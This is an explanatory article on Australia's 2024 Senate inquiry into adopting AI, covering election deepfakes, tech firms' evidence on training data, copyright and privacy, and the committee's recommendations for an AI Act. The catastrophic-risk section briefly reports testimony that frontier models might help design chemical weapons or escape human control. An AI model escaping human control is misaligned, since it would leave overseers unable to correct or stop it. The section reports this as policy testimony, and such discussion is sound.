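# The Australian Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (2024)

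## What was the committee, and how did it work?

The Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence was a temporary committee of six members of the Australian Senate, the upper house of the federal Parliament. Labor senator Tony Sheldon chaired the committee, which inquired into the opportunities and risks of AI for Australia between March and November 2024. In October it published an interim report on elections, and in November it published a final report with 13 recommendations, including one for a single AI law covering the whole economy.

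The Senate sets up a select committee for one inquiry, and the committee ends when it reports. It can invite written submissions, call for documents, question witnesses in public and give them "questions on notice" to answer in writing after the hearing. It cannot make law or oblige a minister to do anything. The government may accept its recommendations, reject them or delay responding. In this case the government took about sixteen months to reply. In March 2026 the Australian Government (2026) answered both reports together and wrote that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks.

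### Origins and members

The Coalition, the alliance of the Liberal and National parties, was then in opposition and made the first push for an inquiry. On 26 February 2024, Queensland senator James McGrath gave notice of a motion for a joint committee, one with members from both houses of Parliament. *Labor & Greens Reject Inquiry Into Artificial Intelligence* (McGrath, 2024) reports that Labor and the Greens voted down a motion by McGrath for such a committee on 18 March. David Pocock's *Voting Record* (2024) gives the same date for the vote and lists Pocock, an independent senator, as abstaining.

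The records are slightly inconsistent. The Australian Senate's *Procedural Information Bulletin No. 380* (2024) lists the February notice as withdrawn and McGrath's notice of 18 March as being for a committee of senators only. The motion in Pocock's record also has "Risks" in its title where the February notice had "Threats", so McGrath may have replaced one joint-committee motion with another before the vote.

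Eight days later the Senate set up a committee after all, on a motion for Labor's Tim Ayres, the Greens' David Shoebridge and Pocock. Labor and the Greens evidently did not object to an inquiry itself, and the rival designs differed most clearly in who would run it. McGrath's Senate version had eight seats, three of them for the opposition, and an opposition chair. The resolution of 26 March provided for six members: two government senators, two from the opposition, one Green and one from a minor party or the independents. It gave the chair to the government and reserved the deputy chair for someone outside both major parties. McGrath tried unsuccessfully to amend the resolution to give the opposition the deputy chair. His original idea of a joint committee was later revived. According to the campaign group GetUp, Parliament established a joint committee on AI on 20 August 2026, and the Liberal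 Party of Australia, in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed it as the Opposition's initiative.

The members took their seats on 27 March 2024 and elected Sheldon and Shoebridge the next day, as the Senate Committee Office (2024) recorded.

| Senator | Party | State or territory | Role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tony Sheldon | Labor | New South Wales | Chair |
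| David Shoebridge | Greens | New South Wales | Deputy chair |
| Fatima Payman | Labor | Western Australia | Member until 4 July 2024 |
| Lisa Darmanin | Labor | Victoria | Member from 4 July 2024 |
| James McGrath | Liberal National Party | Queensland | Member |
| Linda Reynolds | Liberal | Western Australia | Member |
| David Pocock | Independent | Australian Capital Territory | Member |

Some copies of this list give Reynolds as a Labor senator. She was a Liberal, as the committee's own page, *Members*, has it.

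Sheldon came to the Senate in 2019 after leading the Transport Workers' Union as national secretary. At the union and in Parliament, much of his public work concerned insecure jobs, including those of drivers who get their work through apps. That background probably influenced the inquiry. The Senate gave the committee seven terms of reference: trends in AI, especially generative AI; risks such as bias, discrimination and error; overseas approaches; beneficial uses, for example in health and climate management; a responsible AI industry; threats to democracy; and environmental impacts. None of these mentions jobs, but the final report has a whole chapter on industry, business and workers.

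### The timetable

The committee received 245 public submissions and held six days of hearings, according to *Introduction and background*, the first chapter of its final report. It sat in Canberra on 20 May, in Sydney on 21 May, and again in Canberra on 16 and 17 July, 16 August and 11 September. The Senate had asked for a report by 19 September, but two days before that deadline it extended the date to 26 November so that the committee could consider the effect of generative AI on the United States election of 5 November.

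The committee received most of its evidence before the government published its detailed plan for regulating AI in September. The Senate Committee Office had counted 230 submissions by the end of June, and five of the six hearing days were over when the plan came out. So most witnesses gave their views on AI law without having seen the scheme that the committee would later judge.

### The government's plan for AI rules

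That scheme had been in development for more than a year. In mid-2023 the government ran a public consultation on "safe and responsible AI", which drew 510 submissions, and in January 2024 it published an interim response. According to *Regulating the AI industry in Australia*, the second chapter of the committee's final report, the government had concluded that existing laws "do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur", and that the gaps were widest for high-risk uses and for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The government wanted to leave low-risk uses largely alone and would consider mandatory duties for high-risk ones. It appointed a temporary group of experts (twelve, according to InnovationAus' *Australia proposes mandatory guardrails for AI*) to advise on what those duties should be.

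The result was a proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The lawyers Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024) noted in *Taking responsibility* that consultation on it ran from 5 September to 4 October 2024. The proposals paper went further than the January response and called the current regulatory system "not fit for purpose".

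The new duties would apply only to high-risk AI, meaning AI whose possible harm is serious enough to justify extra legal obligations. A system could be classed as high-risk in two ways, one of which was through its intended or foreseeable use. The department proposed principles for assessing how badly a use could affect people's rights, health and safety or legal position, or harm groups, the economy, the environment or the rule of law. It also asked whether a fixed list of high-risk uses, like the one in the European Union's AI Act, would work better.

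The other route was for general-purpose AI models, which the department defined as models capable of being used, or adapted for use, for a variety of purposes, either directly or as part of other systems. The large language models behind chatbots are an example. These models have no single use to assess in advance, so the department treated them separately from the test based on uses.

Automated decision-making overlaps with AI but is a different category. The committee took it to cover the use of automated systems in any part of a decision, from guiding an official through the relevant law to making the final decision. This includes systems without AI, such as a program that calculates a welfare payment by fixed rules, but not AI that plays no part in decisions, such as a chatbot that writes poems. The government was working on rules for its own automated decisions in a separate reform.

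For high-risk AI the department proposed ten "mandatory guardrails". They would bind both developers, who build or adapt AI, and deployers, who supply or use it to provide a product or service. In short form, each organisation would have to:

1. set up and publish an accountability process, with someone responsible for compliance;
2. run a risk management process;
3. protect its systems and manage the quality and origin of its data;
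4. test its models and systems, and monitor them once they are in use;
5. make sure that people can oversee the system and step in;
6. tell users when AI makes a decision, talks to them or generates content;
7. give the people affected a way to challenge the outcome;
8. share information about data, models and systems with others in the supply chain;
9. keep records that let outsiders check compliance;
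10. carry out an assessment to show that it complies.

The department offered three options for turning these into law but did not choose between them. A program that ranks job applications can serve as an example. The department itself cited this kind of product as one that had already done harm, since some résumé-screening tools have discriminated against applicants by sex or ethnic group.

Under Option 1, the domain-specific approach, Parliament would write the guardrails into existing laws, field by field. The duties for the ranking program would come from, say, amended workplace or anti-discrimination law. If the same vendor also sold a version that ranked loan applicants, the guardrails would not apply to that version until Parliament amended credit law, and the two sets of duties might not match.

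Option 2, the framework approach, would put the definition of high-risk AI and the guardrails into one new Act, and Parliament would then amend existing laws to apply them. The vendor would face the same duties in hiring as in lending. However, existing regulators would still enforce the guardrails, which might not apply to a product that no existing law covers.

Option 3 was a new AI Act for the whole economy, which would place the duties directly on the vendor and the employer.

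The choice matters more for the language model that the vendor may have built the ranking program on than for the program itself. The model's developer sells to every field but isn't part of any of them. The department itself said that Australia had few rules aimed specifically at developing AI, so there would be very little for Option 1 to amend. The committee eventually chose Option 3.

### The interim report on elections

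Australia had to hold a federal election by May 2025, so the committee dealt with that subject first. It tabled its interim report on 10 October 2024. (The final report gives the year as 2023, a misprint, since the committee did not exist then.)

The main worry was deepfakes, which are realistic fake video, audio or images made with AI. In *Impacts of AI on democracy*, the main chapter of the interim report, the committee said that people would almost certainly try to spread AI disinformation during the coming campaign, and that the law could do little about it. The Australian Electoral Commission (AEC), which runs federal elections, can act against material that misleads people about how to cast a vote, and political advertising must carry a statement of who authorised it. Neither rule covers a fake clip of a party leader announcing a policy the leader never held. The commission's head,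 Tom Rogers, did not want the job of judging such clips and told the senators that it carried "a real risk of ruining the AEC's neutrality".

One possible model was South Korea's ban on deepfakes in campaigning during the 90 days before its April 2024 election, under which authorities found 388 violations. The committee accepted that such a ban could work in Australia but thought there was too little time to design one properly. It first wanted to know how to protect satire, whether a ban would be compatible with the freedom of political communication that the courts find implied in the Constitution, and who would enforce it given Rogers's reluctance.

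Its five recommendations, in the *Interim report* (2024), followed from that caution:

- Before the 2025 election, the government should bring in voluntary codes on watermarking and credentialling, which mark content as AI-generated or attach a record of its origin.
- It should review stronger measures, including mandatory codes and a ban on political deepfakes, in time to legislate before the following election, which Information Age's *Misinformation in federal election a near certainty* places in 2028.
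- Any such law should fit with the guardrails, with the government's bill on online misinformation and with its planned laws on truth in political advertising.
- The guardrails should cover AI used in elections.
- The government should look at ways to improve Australians' understanding of AI, including that of parliamentarians.

The first of these, on voluntary codes, seems inconsistent with the committee's own reasoning. A few paragraphs earlier, the committee wrote that it was "unconvinced" that such codes would be effective in the end. It seems to have settled on them because it had ruled out a law in time for 2025.

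Four of the six senators attached their own statements to the interim report, and only the two Labor senators did not. Dudley-Nicholson, in *AI deepfake ads set to screen during federal election*, reported for the news agency AAP that the interim report had failed to win majority endorsement. That is fair as a count, but the four senators took opposing positions.

In *Additional comments from the Australian Greens*, Shoebridge complained that nothing in the recommendations would deal with the problem by the 2025 election. He had proposed a narrow ban on unauthorised AI-generated videos of candidates. It would have run from the formal start of the election until the day after the vote, with exemptions for satire and news reporting, and lapsed when the new Parliament began. The satire exemption partly addresses the committee's concern about satire, but the proposal does not settle who would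 enforce the ban.

Pocock went much further in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*. He asked for a legislated ban on any generative AI content in election material before the 2025 vote, followed by mandatory codes. He argued that Australia had held 47 federal elections without generative AI and could hold one more while it worked out the rules. A ban that broad would presumably also have covered harmless uses, such as an AI-drawn background in a leaflet.

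In their *Dissenting report*, Coalition senators McGrath and Reynolds strongly opposed only the third recommendation, on free speech grounds. It took for granted two government projects that they rejected outright: the misinformation bill, which they called "dystopian", and truth-in-advertising laws. They argued that telling truth from opinion is subjective, and a job for voters and civil society rather than officials. They did not oppose the voluntary codes or the election guardrails in principle, but reserved their final position until they had seen how the United States handled its own election. They also welcomed a review of deepfake laws, provided it was not rushed.

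The committee reported that AI "appears not to have had a significant impact" on the 2024 US election, with relatively few reports of deepfakes. There was plenty of disinformation, some of it from Russia, but several of the more notable incidents, such as fake videos of ballot fraud and hoax bomb threats to polling places, involved no AI-generated content. The committee still stood by its five recommendations. Its finding on the US election deserves only modest weight because it published the finding three weeks after polling day, cited no study or witness for it, and had held its last public hearing in September, almost two months before the vote.

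## What did AI companies and other witnesses tell the committee?

The committee's full final report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), lists ten witnesses from four of the large AI developers. The Parliament of Australia's *Submissions and additional information* shows that all four companies also made written submissions, as did OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

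| Company | Submission | Hearing | Witnesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | No. 145 | 16 August 2024 | Tulsee Doshi, Lucinda Longcroft |
| Amazon | No. 184 | 16 August 2024 | Nicole Foster, Matt Levey |
| Microsoft | No. 158 | 16 August 2024 | Steven Worrall, Lee Hickin, Sarah Carney, John Galligan |
| Meta | No. 220 | 11 September 2024 | Melinda Claybaugh, Simon Milner |
| OpenAI | No. 51 | None | None |

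OpenAI's submission dealt partly with ways to detect AI-made content, according to Muscat (2024), in *OpenAI working on ways to detect content made by AI*. Its absence from the hearings meant that senators never questioned the company in public. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is on neither the witness list nor the list of named submitters. (Nine submitters withheld their names and one submission is confidential, so a submission from Anthropic isn't strictly impossible.)

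The senators pressed Google, Amazon and Meta hardest on what the companies had used to train their models. After the hearings, Sheldon sent each company a long list of written questions. The companies took between eleven days and a month to reply, according to the dates in Parliament of Australia's *Additional Documents*, so the gaps in their answers were probably not due to haste.

### Personal data

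Doshi, a Google product director, told the senators that the company does not train models on the data of Cloud and Workspace customers (mostly organisations that pay for its computing and office software) unless they give written permission or opt in. On Gmail and Google Books, Doshi said only that Google trains its models on publicly available information from the web. Sheldon then sent Google a list of 28 of its products and asked which had supplied user data for training. Google gave the same general answer for the whole list and referred to its privacy policy.

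Taken literally, that answer rules out private emails, which are not publicly available. It does not rule out a public YouTube video.

Amazon confirmed that it had used a "limited number of voice recordings" from Alexa, its home voice assistant, to improve the service. It responded to most other questions about Alexa by referring to its terms of use and privacy policy, which did not contain the answers. When asked whether it trained on material from Prime Video, Kindle or Audible, it said "we don't disclose specific sources of our training data".

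Meta's evidence got the most attention. Sheldon asked Claybaugh, the company's global privacy policy director, whether Meta had used Australians' posts from as far back as 2007. "We have not done that," Claybaugh said, as reported by Evans (2024) in *Facebook admits to scraping every Australian adult user's public photos and posts*. Shoebridge then said that Meta had taken every public photo and text posted on Facebook and Instagram since 2007, unless people had deliberately set their posts to private. Claybaugh answered, "Correct." This confirmed that the posts went back to 2007, but some coverage, such as South Western Times' *Meta executives confirm tech giant scraping public data since 2007*, dated the scraping itself to that year.

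The final report is misleading on one point about children. Meta had told the committee that it did not use data from the accounts of under-18s, and the committee wrote that the company did not answer when asked about photos of children on adults' accounts. That is true of Meta's written answers, but at the hearing Claybaugh acknowledged that Meta would use public photos of Sheldon's children if they were on his account. Meta would not say whether it used messages from Messenger or WhatsApp, or photos that users had posted before turning 18. Claybaugh said "I can't speak to what people did or did not know" when asked whether anyone in 2007 could have knowingly consented to AI training.

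Meta let users in the European Union opt out of having their posts used to train AI, but Australians could only hide their posts from public view. Meta's witnesses said no Australian law required the company to offer an opt-out, according to InnovationAus' *Meta admits scraping Australian users' posts to train AI*.

Sheldon called Meta's use of the photos "an unprecedented violation". Dudley-Nicholson's *Privacy law calls as Meta admits farming Aussie photos* quotes Sheldon as saying that Meta "must think we're mugs" if it expected people to believe that someone who uploaded a family photo in 2007 had agreed to this, and that privacy law should change if it allowed such use. Milner, a Meta vice-president, defended the practice at the hearing, saying that more local data would help to reduce bias in the models and that asking people to opt in every time would be "extremely annoying for most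 people". He also admitted that Meta's 20,000-word privacy policy was onerous.

### The companies' defence

Google, Amazon and Meta argued that they trained on publicly available information and that website owners could opt out. Owners can do this with a file called robots.txt, which lists pages that automated programs should not visit. For their own users' data, the companies relied on the privacy policies and terms of use those users had accepted.

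The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence found the answers "largely opaque". It objected that, outside Google Cloud and Workspace, people had to opt out and would learn that they could only by reading the policies. It cited a study finding that an average Australian would need 46 hours a month to read every privacy policy they encountered. The committee's description was too generous to Facebook, since Meta offered Australians no opt-out apart from hiding their posts. The robots.txt file is not much help to them either, because a site's owner controls it, and Meta owns Facebook.

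Claybaugh's confirmation about public posts is good evidence because it was against Meta's interest and contradicted her own first reply. The assurances are weaker evidence. No outsider had checked Meta's claim that it does not use private posts, and the company had no duty to disclose what it used. As Ford and Jethani (2024) wrote the day after the hearing, "we will have to take their word for it". But a refusal to answer does not prove that a company used the data in question. Amazon's answers don't show whether it kept its sources secret because of competitors, lawsuits or something worse.

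Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index gives some outside support to the committee's complaint about secrecy. It scores models on 100 indicators covering the resources used to build a model, the model itself and its later use. In the May 2024 edition, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 49, Google's Gemini 47 and Amazon's Titan 41, among the lowest scores that year. Disclosure was poorest on training data, especially on whether it included copyrighted, licensed or personal material. The companies have long since replaced these models. The index also measures only disclosure, so a developer that used material without permission could still score well if it disclosed this.

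### Copyrighted works

Longcroft of Google was more forthcoming about copyright than the others. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers*, the fourth chapter of the final report, she conceded that Google trains on copyrighted works without permission or payment. She argued that copyright lasts for at least 70 years, so a model trained only on older works would have little information about modern events or subjects such as LGBTQI rights, and would be biased as a result. Her argument does not explain why developers should get recent works for free. The Copyright Agency, which licenses works for authors and publishers, told the committee that developers could already obtain a vast range of content lawfully, including under licence.

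Amazon would not say whether it used copyrighted works without permission, but said that it was a rights holder itself and respected artists' rights. Meta said it had used too much data to know definitively which items were under copyright. That is more plausible for billions of web pages than for books, and Meta was then facing lawsuits in the United States for training on a database of more than 200,000 pirated books, up to 18,000 of them Australian.

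InDaily's *Amazon wants AI-voice audiobooks and copyright law change* (2024) reported that Amazon and Google also wanted Australia to loosen its copyright law. Foster, who works on AI policy at Amazon, argued that strict rules could keep Australian material out of training data and leave the country's culture poorly represented in AI. The committee asked whether Amazon's concern for Australian culture extended to paying Australian creators, but the company did not respond. The committee called Amazon's argument "farcical". A copyright advisory group for schools and vocational colleges also wanted a change, and told the inquiry that Australian law was an obstacle to developing and using AI.

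The committee repeatedly called the companies' conduct "theft", which went further than the legal evidence it received. The Australian Copyright Council had said that copying works to train AI without a licence "may constitute an infringement", and that exceptions for purposes such as study, criticism and parody would probably not apply. The committee wrote that if the practice was not already unlawful, it should be.

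The committee had a stronger case against Doshi's answer about training data. Asked why Google would not disclose this data, Doshi cited users' privacy and the importance of "protecting IP and information that contributes to industry competitiveness". The committee thought it hypocritical for Google to protect its own intellectual property by hiding what it had taken from others. Trade secrets and copyright are different rights, but here secrecy obstructs copyright, because authors can hardly claim payment for their work if they cannot find out whether a company used it.

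### Work and the creative industries

Two unions told the inquiry that voice actors had to sign contracts allowing future use of their voices, and that someone had cloned one Australian actor's voice without his knowledge. Amazon was meanwhile testing AI narrators for audiobooks. Levey, its head of public policy in Australia, called this a limited project and said that some publishers and creators might prefer the technology. Sheldon replied that contracts from Audible, Amazon's audiobook business, gave actors little choice. "You've demanded consent," he said, calling this "reprehensible", AAP reported.

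Other creative workers mostly described what they feared. In a survey of Australian Writers' Guild members, 94 per cent of respondents expected AI to harm their livelihoods, and in another survey 82 per cent of music creators said that it might stop them making a living from their work. In a Creative Australia survey, however, 43 per cent of composers and 29 per cent of writers thought that AI would increase their own opportunities to earn. None of these surveys measured lost income. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander groups could point to an existing harm, since non-Indigenous people already copy their art on a large scale. The National Association for the Visual Arts said that generative AI made this copying faster and easier.

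Unions also gave evidence about other kinds of work:

- The Victorian Trades Hall Council warned of mass job losses and of surveillance, such as logging workers' keystrokes. It said that Amazon warehouse workers could receive warnings for taking too long in the bathroom.
- The Shop, Distributive and Allied Employees Association said that rostering apps bypassed consultation and forced casual workers to keep checking for shifts.
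- The Finance Sector Union expected the losses to fall mostly on people in jobs with lower education requirements, and doubted that they would move into the new jobs that AI created.

The French data protection authority had fined Amazon €32 million for "excessively intrusive" monitoring of warehouse staff. Amazon told the committee that it did not use the technology in question in Australia and would support "reasonable limits" on surveillance. The unions saw value in some uses of AI. The Australian Council of Trade Unions praised those that assist people at work, such as helping doctors read scans.

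Microsoft's evidence was far more optimistic. Worrall, a corporate vice-president, cited forecasts that AI could create 200,000 jobs in Australia and add up to $115 billion a year to the economy. The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, gave the same $115 billion as one estimate for 2030, equal to about 5 per cent of GDP, but warned that robust forecasts were difficult. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry cited a range of $170 billion to $600 billion for AI and automation together. Estimates this far apart suggest that nobody knew the size of the gain precisely. The jobs figure is also weak because it leaves out jobs that AI might replace.

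The Department of Health told the committee about an algorithm that was measurably worse at detecting melanoma in people with darker skin because its developers had trained it mainly on fair-skinned patients.

### Catastrophic risk

Greg Sadler, who heads the Australian policy group Good Ancestors Policy, raised the much larger danger that frontier models might help someone design a chemical weapon or attack safety-critical software, or might escape human control. Sadler appeared on 16 August with Soroush Pour, the chief executive of the AI company Harmony Intelligence.

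Good Ancestors based much of its case on the Bletchley Declaration, which Australia had signed in November 2023. In the declaration, 28 signatories at a summit in Britain recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Good Ancestors pointed out that they had also committed themselves to developing ways to evaluate such models and to supporting international research on their safety. Its *Commonwealth Senate inquiry on adopting AI* proposed an Australian AI safety institute to do this work, which would evaluate advanced systems, drive research on frontier safety and work with similar bodies abroad. The group also wanted Australia's biosecurity rules to require safety screening of synthetic DNA, presumably to make it harder to build a dangerous pathogen.

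The declaration is evidence that governments took the danger seriously, but it does not show how likely a catastrophe is. An institute could be justified before that is settled, because part of its job would be to find out what the models can do. It would also make the government less dependent on developers' accounts of their products. The Kingston AI Group, a group of Australian AI professors, made a related proposal for an audit body that would hold companies to what they say about their products. Neither body could do much about secret training data unless it had the power to demand access.

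The committee accepted that frontier models might pose severe threats to public safety, but it did not mention a safety institute in its conclusions on regulation. Pocock cited Sadler's testimony in his own comments on the final report. The government has since set up a safety institute.

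## What did the final report recommend, and where did its members disagree?

The committee's main recommendation was that the government introduce a new Act to regulate high-risk uses of AI across the economy. None of the six senators opposed this outright, although the two Coalition members wanted such an Act only as a last resort. Members disagreed most sharply over AI at work. The Greens and Pocock mostly wanted the government to go further than the majority report proposed.

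### The case for an AI Act

The committee reached Recommendation 1 mainly by ruling out Option 1, which was to amend existing laws field by field. It thought this would produce separate, inconsistent rules and worsen existing gaps. Governments would reform some fields first, and rights in the others could "fall through the cracks". Parliament might also have to keep updating many statutes as the technology changed.

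The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence saw merit in Option 2, framework legislation, because some existing laws, such as workplace and electoral law, would need amending anyway. But Parliament could make those amendments alongside a standalone Act. The committee accepted that an Act might duplicate some existing duties and asked the government to minimise this. It thought wider coverage, better coordination and consistency with foreign laws outweighed the duplication.

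This argument is good against Option 1 but weaker against Option 2, which would also have given every field the same guardrails. Option 3 differed from Option 2 mainly in coverage and enforcement, and the committee said little about enforcement. According to the final report's fifth chapter, *Automated decision-making* (Parliament of Australia), the campaign group Digital Rights Watch wanted an AI regulator that could impose fines and order companies to retrain faulty systems. The committee made no separate recommendation on a regulator for private companies.

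Some organisations doubted that Australia needed an AI Act. The public broadcaster SBS said standalone legislation was "not necessarily required" and could duplicate existing rules. The Financial Services Council, an industry body, did not want extra red tape where its members' own rules already dealt with the risks. The Governance Institute of Australia pointed to company, privacy and consumer law and asked the government to review how well these worked for AI. DIGI, an association of digital companies, wanted the government to consider clarifying and strengthening existing laws before passing new ones.

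The committee wrote that support for adapting existing laws where possible, and adding AI-specific rules for the gaps, came "particularly from the big tech companies". This understates how broad the support was, since Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, also favoured this approach. The Human Rights Law Centre and the Regional Universities Network instead favoured a law like the European Union's AI Act.

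The government gave the best reply to the doubters in its proposals paper. Many existing laws assume that a person acted or made the decision, so it is unclear who is responsible when an AI system does. People harmed by a system may also be unable to prove it without knowing how the system works.

In their dissenting report, McGrath and Reynolds relied on evidence from the Financial Services Council, the Governance Institute and DIGI. They did "not necessarily oppose" an AI Act, but wanted one only for gaps that Parliament could not close by amending existing laws. They argued that an Act would "invariably infringe on private sector productivity" when Australia's productivity was barely growing, but did not estimate the size of this effect.

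This position fits poorly with the rest of their dissent. They called AI an unprecedented threat to cyber security and privacy, and cited the government's own admission that existing laws do not adequately prevent harm before it occurs. If that is right, the gaps in the law are already large. They also exaggerated in condemning the government's "complete inaction". The government had released the proposals paper, and an August 2024 change to the Criminal Code had clarified that offences for sharing sexual material without consent cover AI-generated material (Australian Government, 2026).

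The disagreement was largely about the burden of proof. The Coalition senators wanted evidence that amending existing laws would be inadequate before Parliament passed a new Act, while the majority thought amendments would leave too much uncovered. The legal gap around developers of general-purpose models is probably the best example of one that would meet the Coalition's test, since few Australian laws deal with developing AI.

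### Would an Act match foreign laws?

The committee claimed that an Act would fit with the "approaches or intended approaches" of the EU, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, including Colorado. Only the EU and Colorado had passed such a law by then, and the claim has become less accurate since.

- **European Union:** The AI Act came into force in August 2024, with its duties starting in stages. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk uses.
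- **Canada:** A similar bill was still before the House of Commons in September 2024. It lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.
- **United Kingdom:** The previous government had relied on existing regulators, which is closer to Option 1. A new government announced in July 2024 that it would introduce an AI bill, but Britain still had no AI Act in December 2026.
- **United States:** Colorado passed an Act on high-risk AI in May 2024, and its legislators later postponed the start from February to June 2026. At the federal level, President Biden's executive order of 2023 relied mostly on guidelines, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

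The committee's argument about gaps in Australian law does not depend on any of this. But a company working in several countries would have gained less from consistency than the committee suggested.

### Which AI would count as high-risk?

In Recommendation 2, the committee proposed defining high-risk AI by general principles and an open list of examples. It thought a list alone would miss new uses and principles alone would create uncertainty. The Law Council of Australia and the Tech Council of Australia, which represents technology companies, had supported this combined approach.

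McGrath and Reynolds replied that sufficiently robust principles would cover everything on the list and make it redundant. They are right that the principles would cover the same ground, but the examples would also save companies some guesswork. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants could look at the list and see that the law applied. Under principles alone, it would have to decide for itself, and a regulator might disagree.

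A list can also include things that the principles might leave out. Recommendation 3 would add general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. This is a problem because the Act would cover high-risk *uses*, and a model is not a use. The same language model can suggest a recipe or screen job applicants, and only the screening is likely to be high-risk. The department had treated models separately from uses, but the committee listed them together.

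The committee cited the developers' secrecy, market power and record of avoiding accountability, their "theft" of copyrighted work, their scraping of personal data and their "disappointing avoidance of this committee's questions". These are mostly complaints about the conduct of a few large companies, and competition, copyright and privacy law seem better suited to dealing with them. The committee also cited the breadth and scale of the models' possible applications, which is the only reason directly about what the models could do. Secrecy is partly relevant too, since outsiders can't easily judge the risks of a model they know little about.

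The committee could have made a better argument from a point it accepted elsewhere in the same chapter, that frontier models might be able to design chemical weapons. The developer of such a model can test for this before release, whereas a company that builds a customer service chatbot on it is poorly placed to do so. But this argument would justify duties for only the most capable models, not every language model. The committee also argued that firms with the resources to build these models could afford to comply. That is true of Google, but not necessarily of a university that trains a small model.

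The EU's AI Act avoids the problem by regulating uses and models separately. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and apply whatever the use. Developers must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Heavier duties, such as evaluating the model for serious risks and reporting serious incidents, apply only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Requiring a summary of training content would have addressed the committee's complaints about secrecy more directly than a high-risk label. However, the committee's summary of the Act, which it took from Universities Australia, left out the rules for models.

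### The Coalition's response to each recommendation

McGrath and Reynolds supported four of the 13 recommendations, two of them with conditions, and opposed one. On the other eight, they took positions between support and opposition. The Australian Government noted in its reply that they did not propose alternatives.

| No. | Recommendation | Coalition senators' position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | New AI Act for the whole economy (Option 3) | Only as a last resort, to fill gaps |
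| 2 | Define high-risk AI by principles plus an open list | List redundant if principles are robust |
| 3 | Put general-purpose models on the list | Same objection |
| 4 | More support for Australian AI capability | Noted its importance |
| 5 | Treat AI that affects rights at work as high-risk | Opposed |
| 6 | Extend work health and safety law to AI risks | Supported, for "legitimate" risks only |
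| 7 | Consult workers and employers on further rules | Supported, without new duties on businesses to consult |
| 8 | Keep consulting creative workers on the use of their work | Opposed copyright breaches; no view on the consultation |
| 9 | Make developers disclose, license and pay for copyrighted training material | Called for openness; no view on a legal duty |
| 10 | Consult urgently on paying creators for AI outputs based on their work | Supported |
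| 11 | Carry out the Privacy Act review's proposals on automated decisions | Reserved |
| 12 | Carry out the Robodebt Royal Commission's proposals on automated decisions | Reserved, but rules should fit with the guardrails |
| 13 | Coordinate the growth of AI infrastructure | Supported |

The dissent also lists a "Recommendation 14", which is actually the fifth recommendation of the interim report. On elections, the two senators had hardened their position since October and now opposed the interim report's voluntary codes for labelling AI content. They argued that labelling needs a clear definition of AI, and that the committee's definition was broad enough to include predictive text, so campaigners would label everything to be safe. This is a good objection to the government's electoral bill, which would have made such labels compulsory, but it is weaker against voluntary codes.

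### Work and workplace safety

Recommendation 5 called for the definition of high-risk AI to include any use that affects people's rights at work. McGrath and Reynolds objected to treating all uses of AI by "people at work" as high-risk, which the committee had not proposed. For example, using a chatbot to draft an email at work does not normally affect anyone's rights.

They still had some reason to worry about red tape. In its chapter on industry, business and workers, the committee discussed an AI system that fills in payroll information from attendance records and was unlikely to be high-risk under the department's principles. The committee called this "concerning" because a payroll error could seriously harm an employee. By that reasoning, almost any AI that handles pay, leave or shifts would be high-risk. The committee also argued that employers have more bargaining power than their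 staff and know more about how the AI works. That is a strong argument for strict rules on hiring and dismissal, but it is less convincing for payroll, where workers can at least compare their payslips with their hours.

The two sides were closer on Recommendation 6, which would apply work health and safety law to the risks of AI. This law already requires employers to identify and reduce risks and to consult their workers, who can stop work if they face serious and imminent danger. Unions and some Australian AI companies liked the model. Michael Gately, chief executive of Trellis Data, compared AI to a manufactured product whose maker must fix defects and pay compensation.

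McGrath and Reynolds agreed as long as the law covered only legitimate risks to health and safety. They rejected the Victorian Trades Hall Council's view that monitoring keystrokes and emails was "dehumanising, invasive and incompatible with fundamental rights". But the council had also said that surveillance led to overwork, stress and burnout, which ordinarily count as health risks. The two senators did not answer that claim.

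They supported consultation on further workplace rules but did not want the government to make businesses consult their staff about AI beyond what the law already required. The Australian Council of Trade Unions had cited data linking worker representation to fewer health and safety risks in workplaces that adopted AI. This is only modest evidence for compulsory consultation, since workplaces with worker representation may be better run in other ways.

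The committee left job losses, retraining and new rights against surveillance to a parallel inquiry in the House of Representatives. Information Age reported that this inquiry later recommended a code of practice on AI at work, with a ban on final decisions "without any human oversight".

### Copyright

Of the committee's three recommendations on copyright, only Recommendation 9 would require developers to act: they would have to be open about the copyrighted works in their training data, and license and pay for them. Senators McGrath and Reynolds called on developers to be "upfront" about their use of copyrighted works but did not say whether the law should require it. At the hearings, Google, Amazon and Meta had been unwilling to disclose much about their training data.

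In Recommendation 10, the committee called for urgent consultation on how to pay creators when companies profit from AI-generated material, but it did not choose a payment scheme. Guilds representing screenwriters and other film workers had asked for continuing payments, arguing that AI could write a successful screenplay only by replicating successful human ones. But a model learns from an enormous number of works, and it is difficult to tell how much any one of them contributed to a particular screenplay.

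It also made no specific recommendation on voice cloning, despite describing the possible loss of earnings for voice artists as "devastating". It did not recommend a change to settle how far copyright protects works that people make with the help of AI, although creative groups had asked for clarity.

### Automated decisions

Recommendations 11 and 12 cover automated decisions, whether or not they use AI. Recommendation 11 would let people ask for meaningful information about how an organisation made a largely automated decision that had a legal or similarly significant effect on them.

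Recommendation 12 is to adopt the Robodebt royal commission's proposals for a consistent legal framework for automation in government services and a body to monitor automated decisions. Robodebt was a welfare scheme under an earlier Coalition government that used averaged income data to claim unlawful debts from hundreds of thousands of people. It relied on a simple calculation rather than AI, so a law on AI alone might not prevent a repeat. Under the proposals, people would get a clear way to seek review and a plain-language explanation, and independent experts could examine the algorithms.

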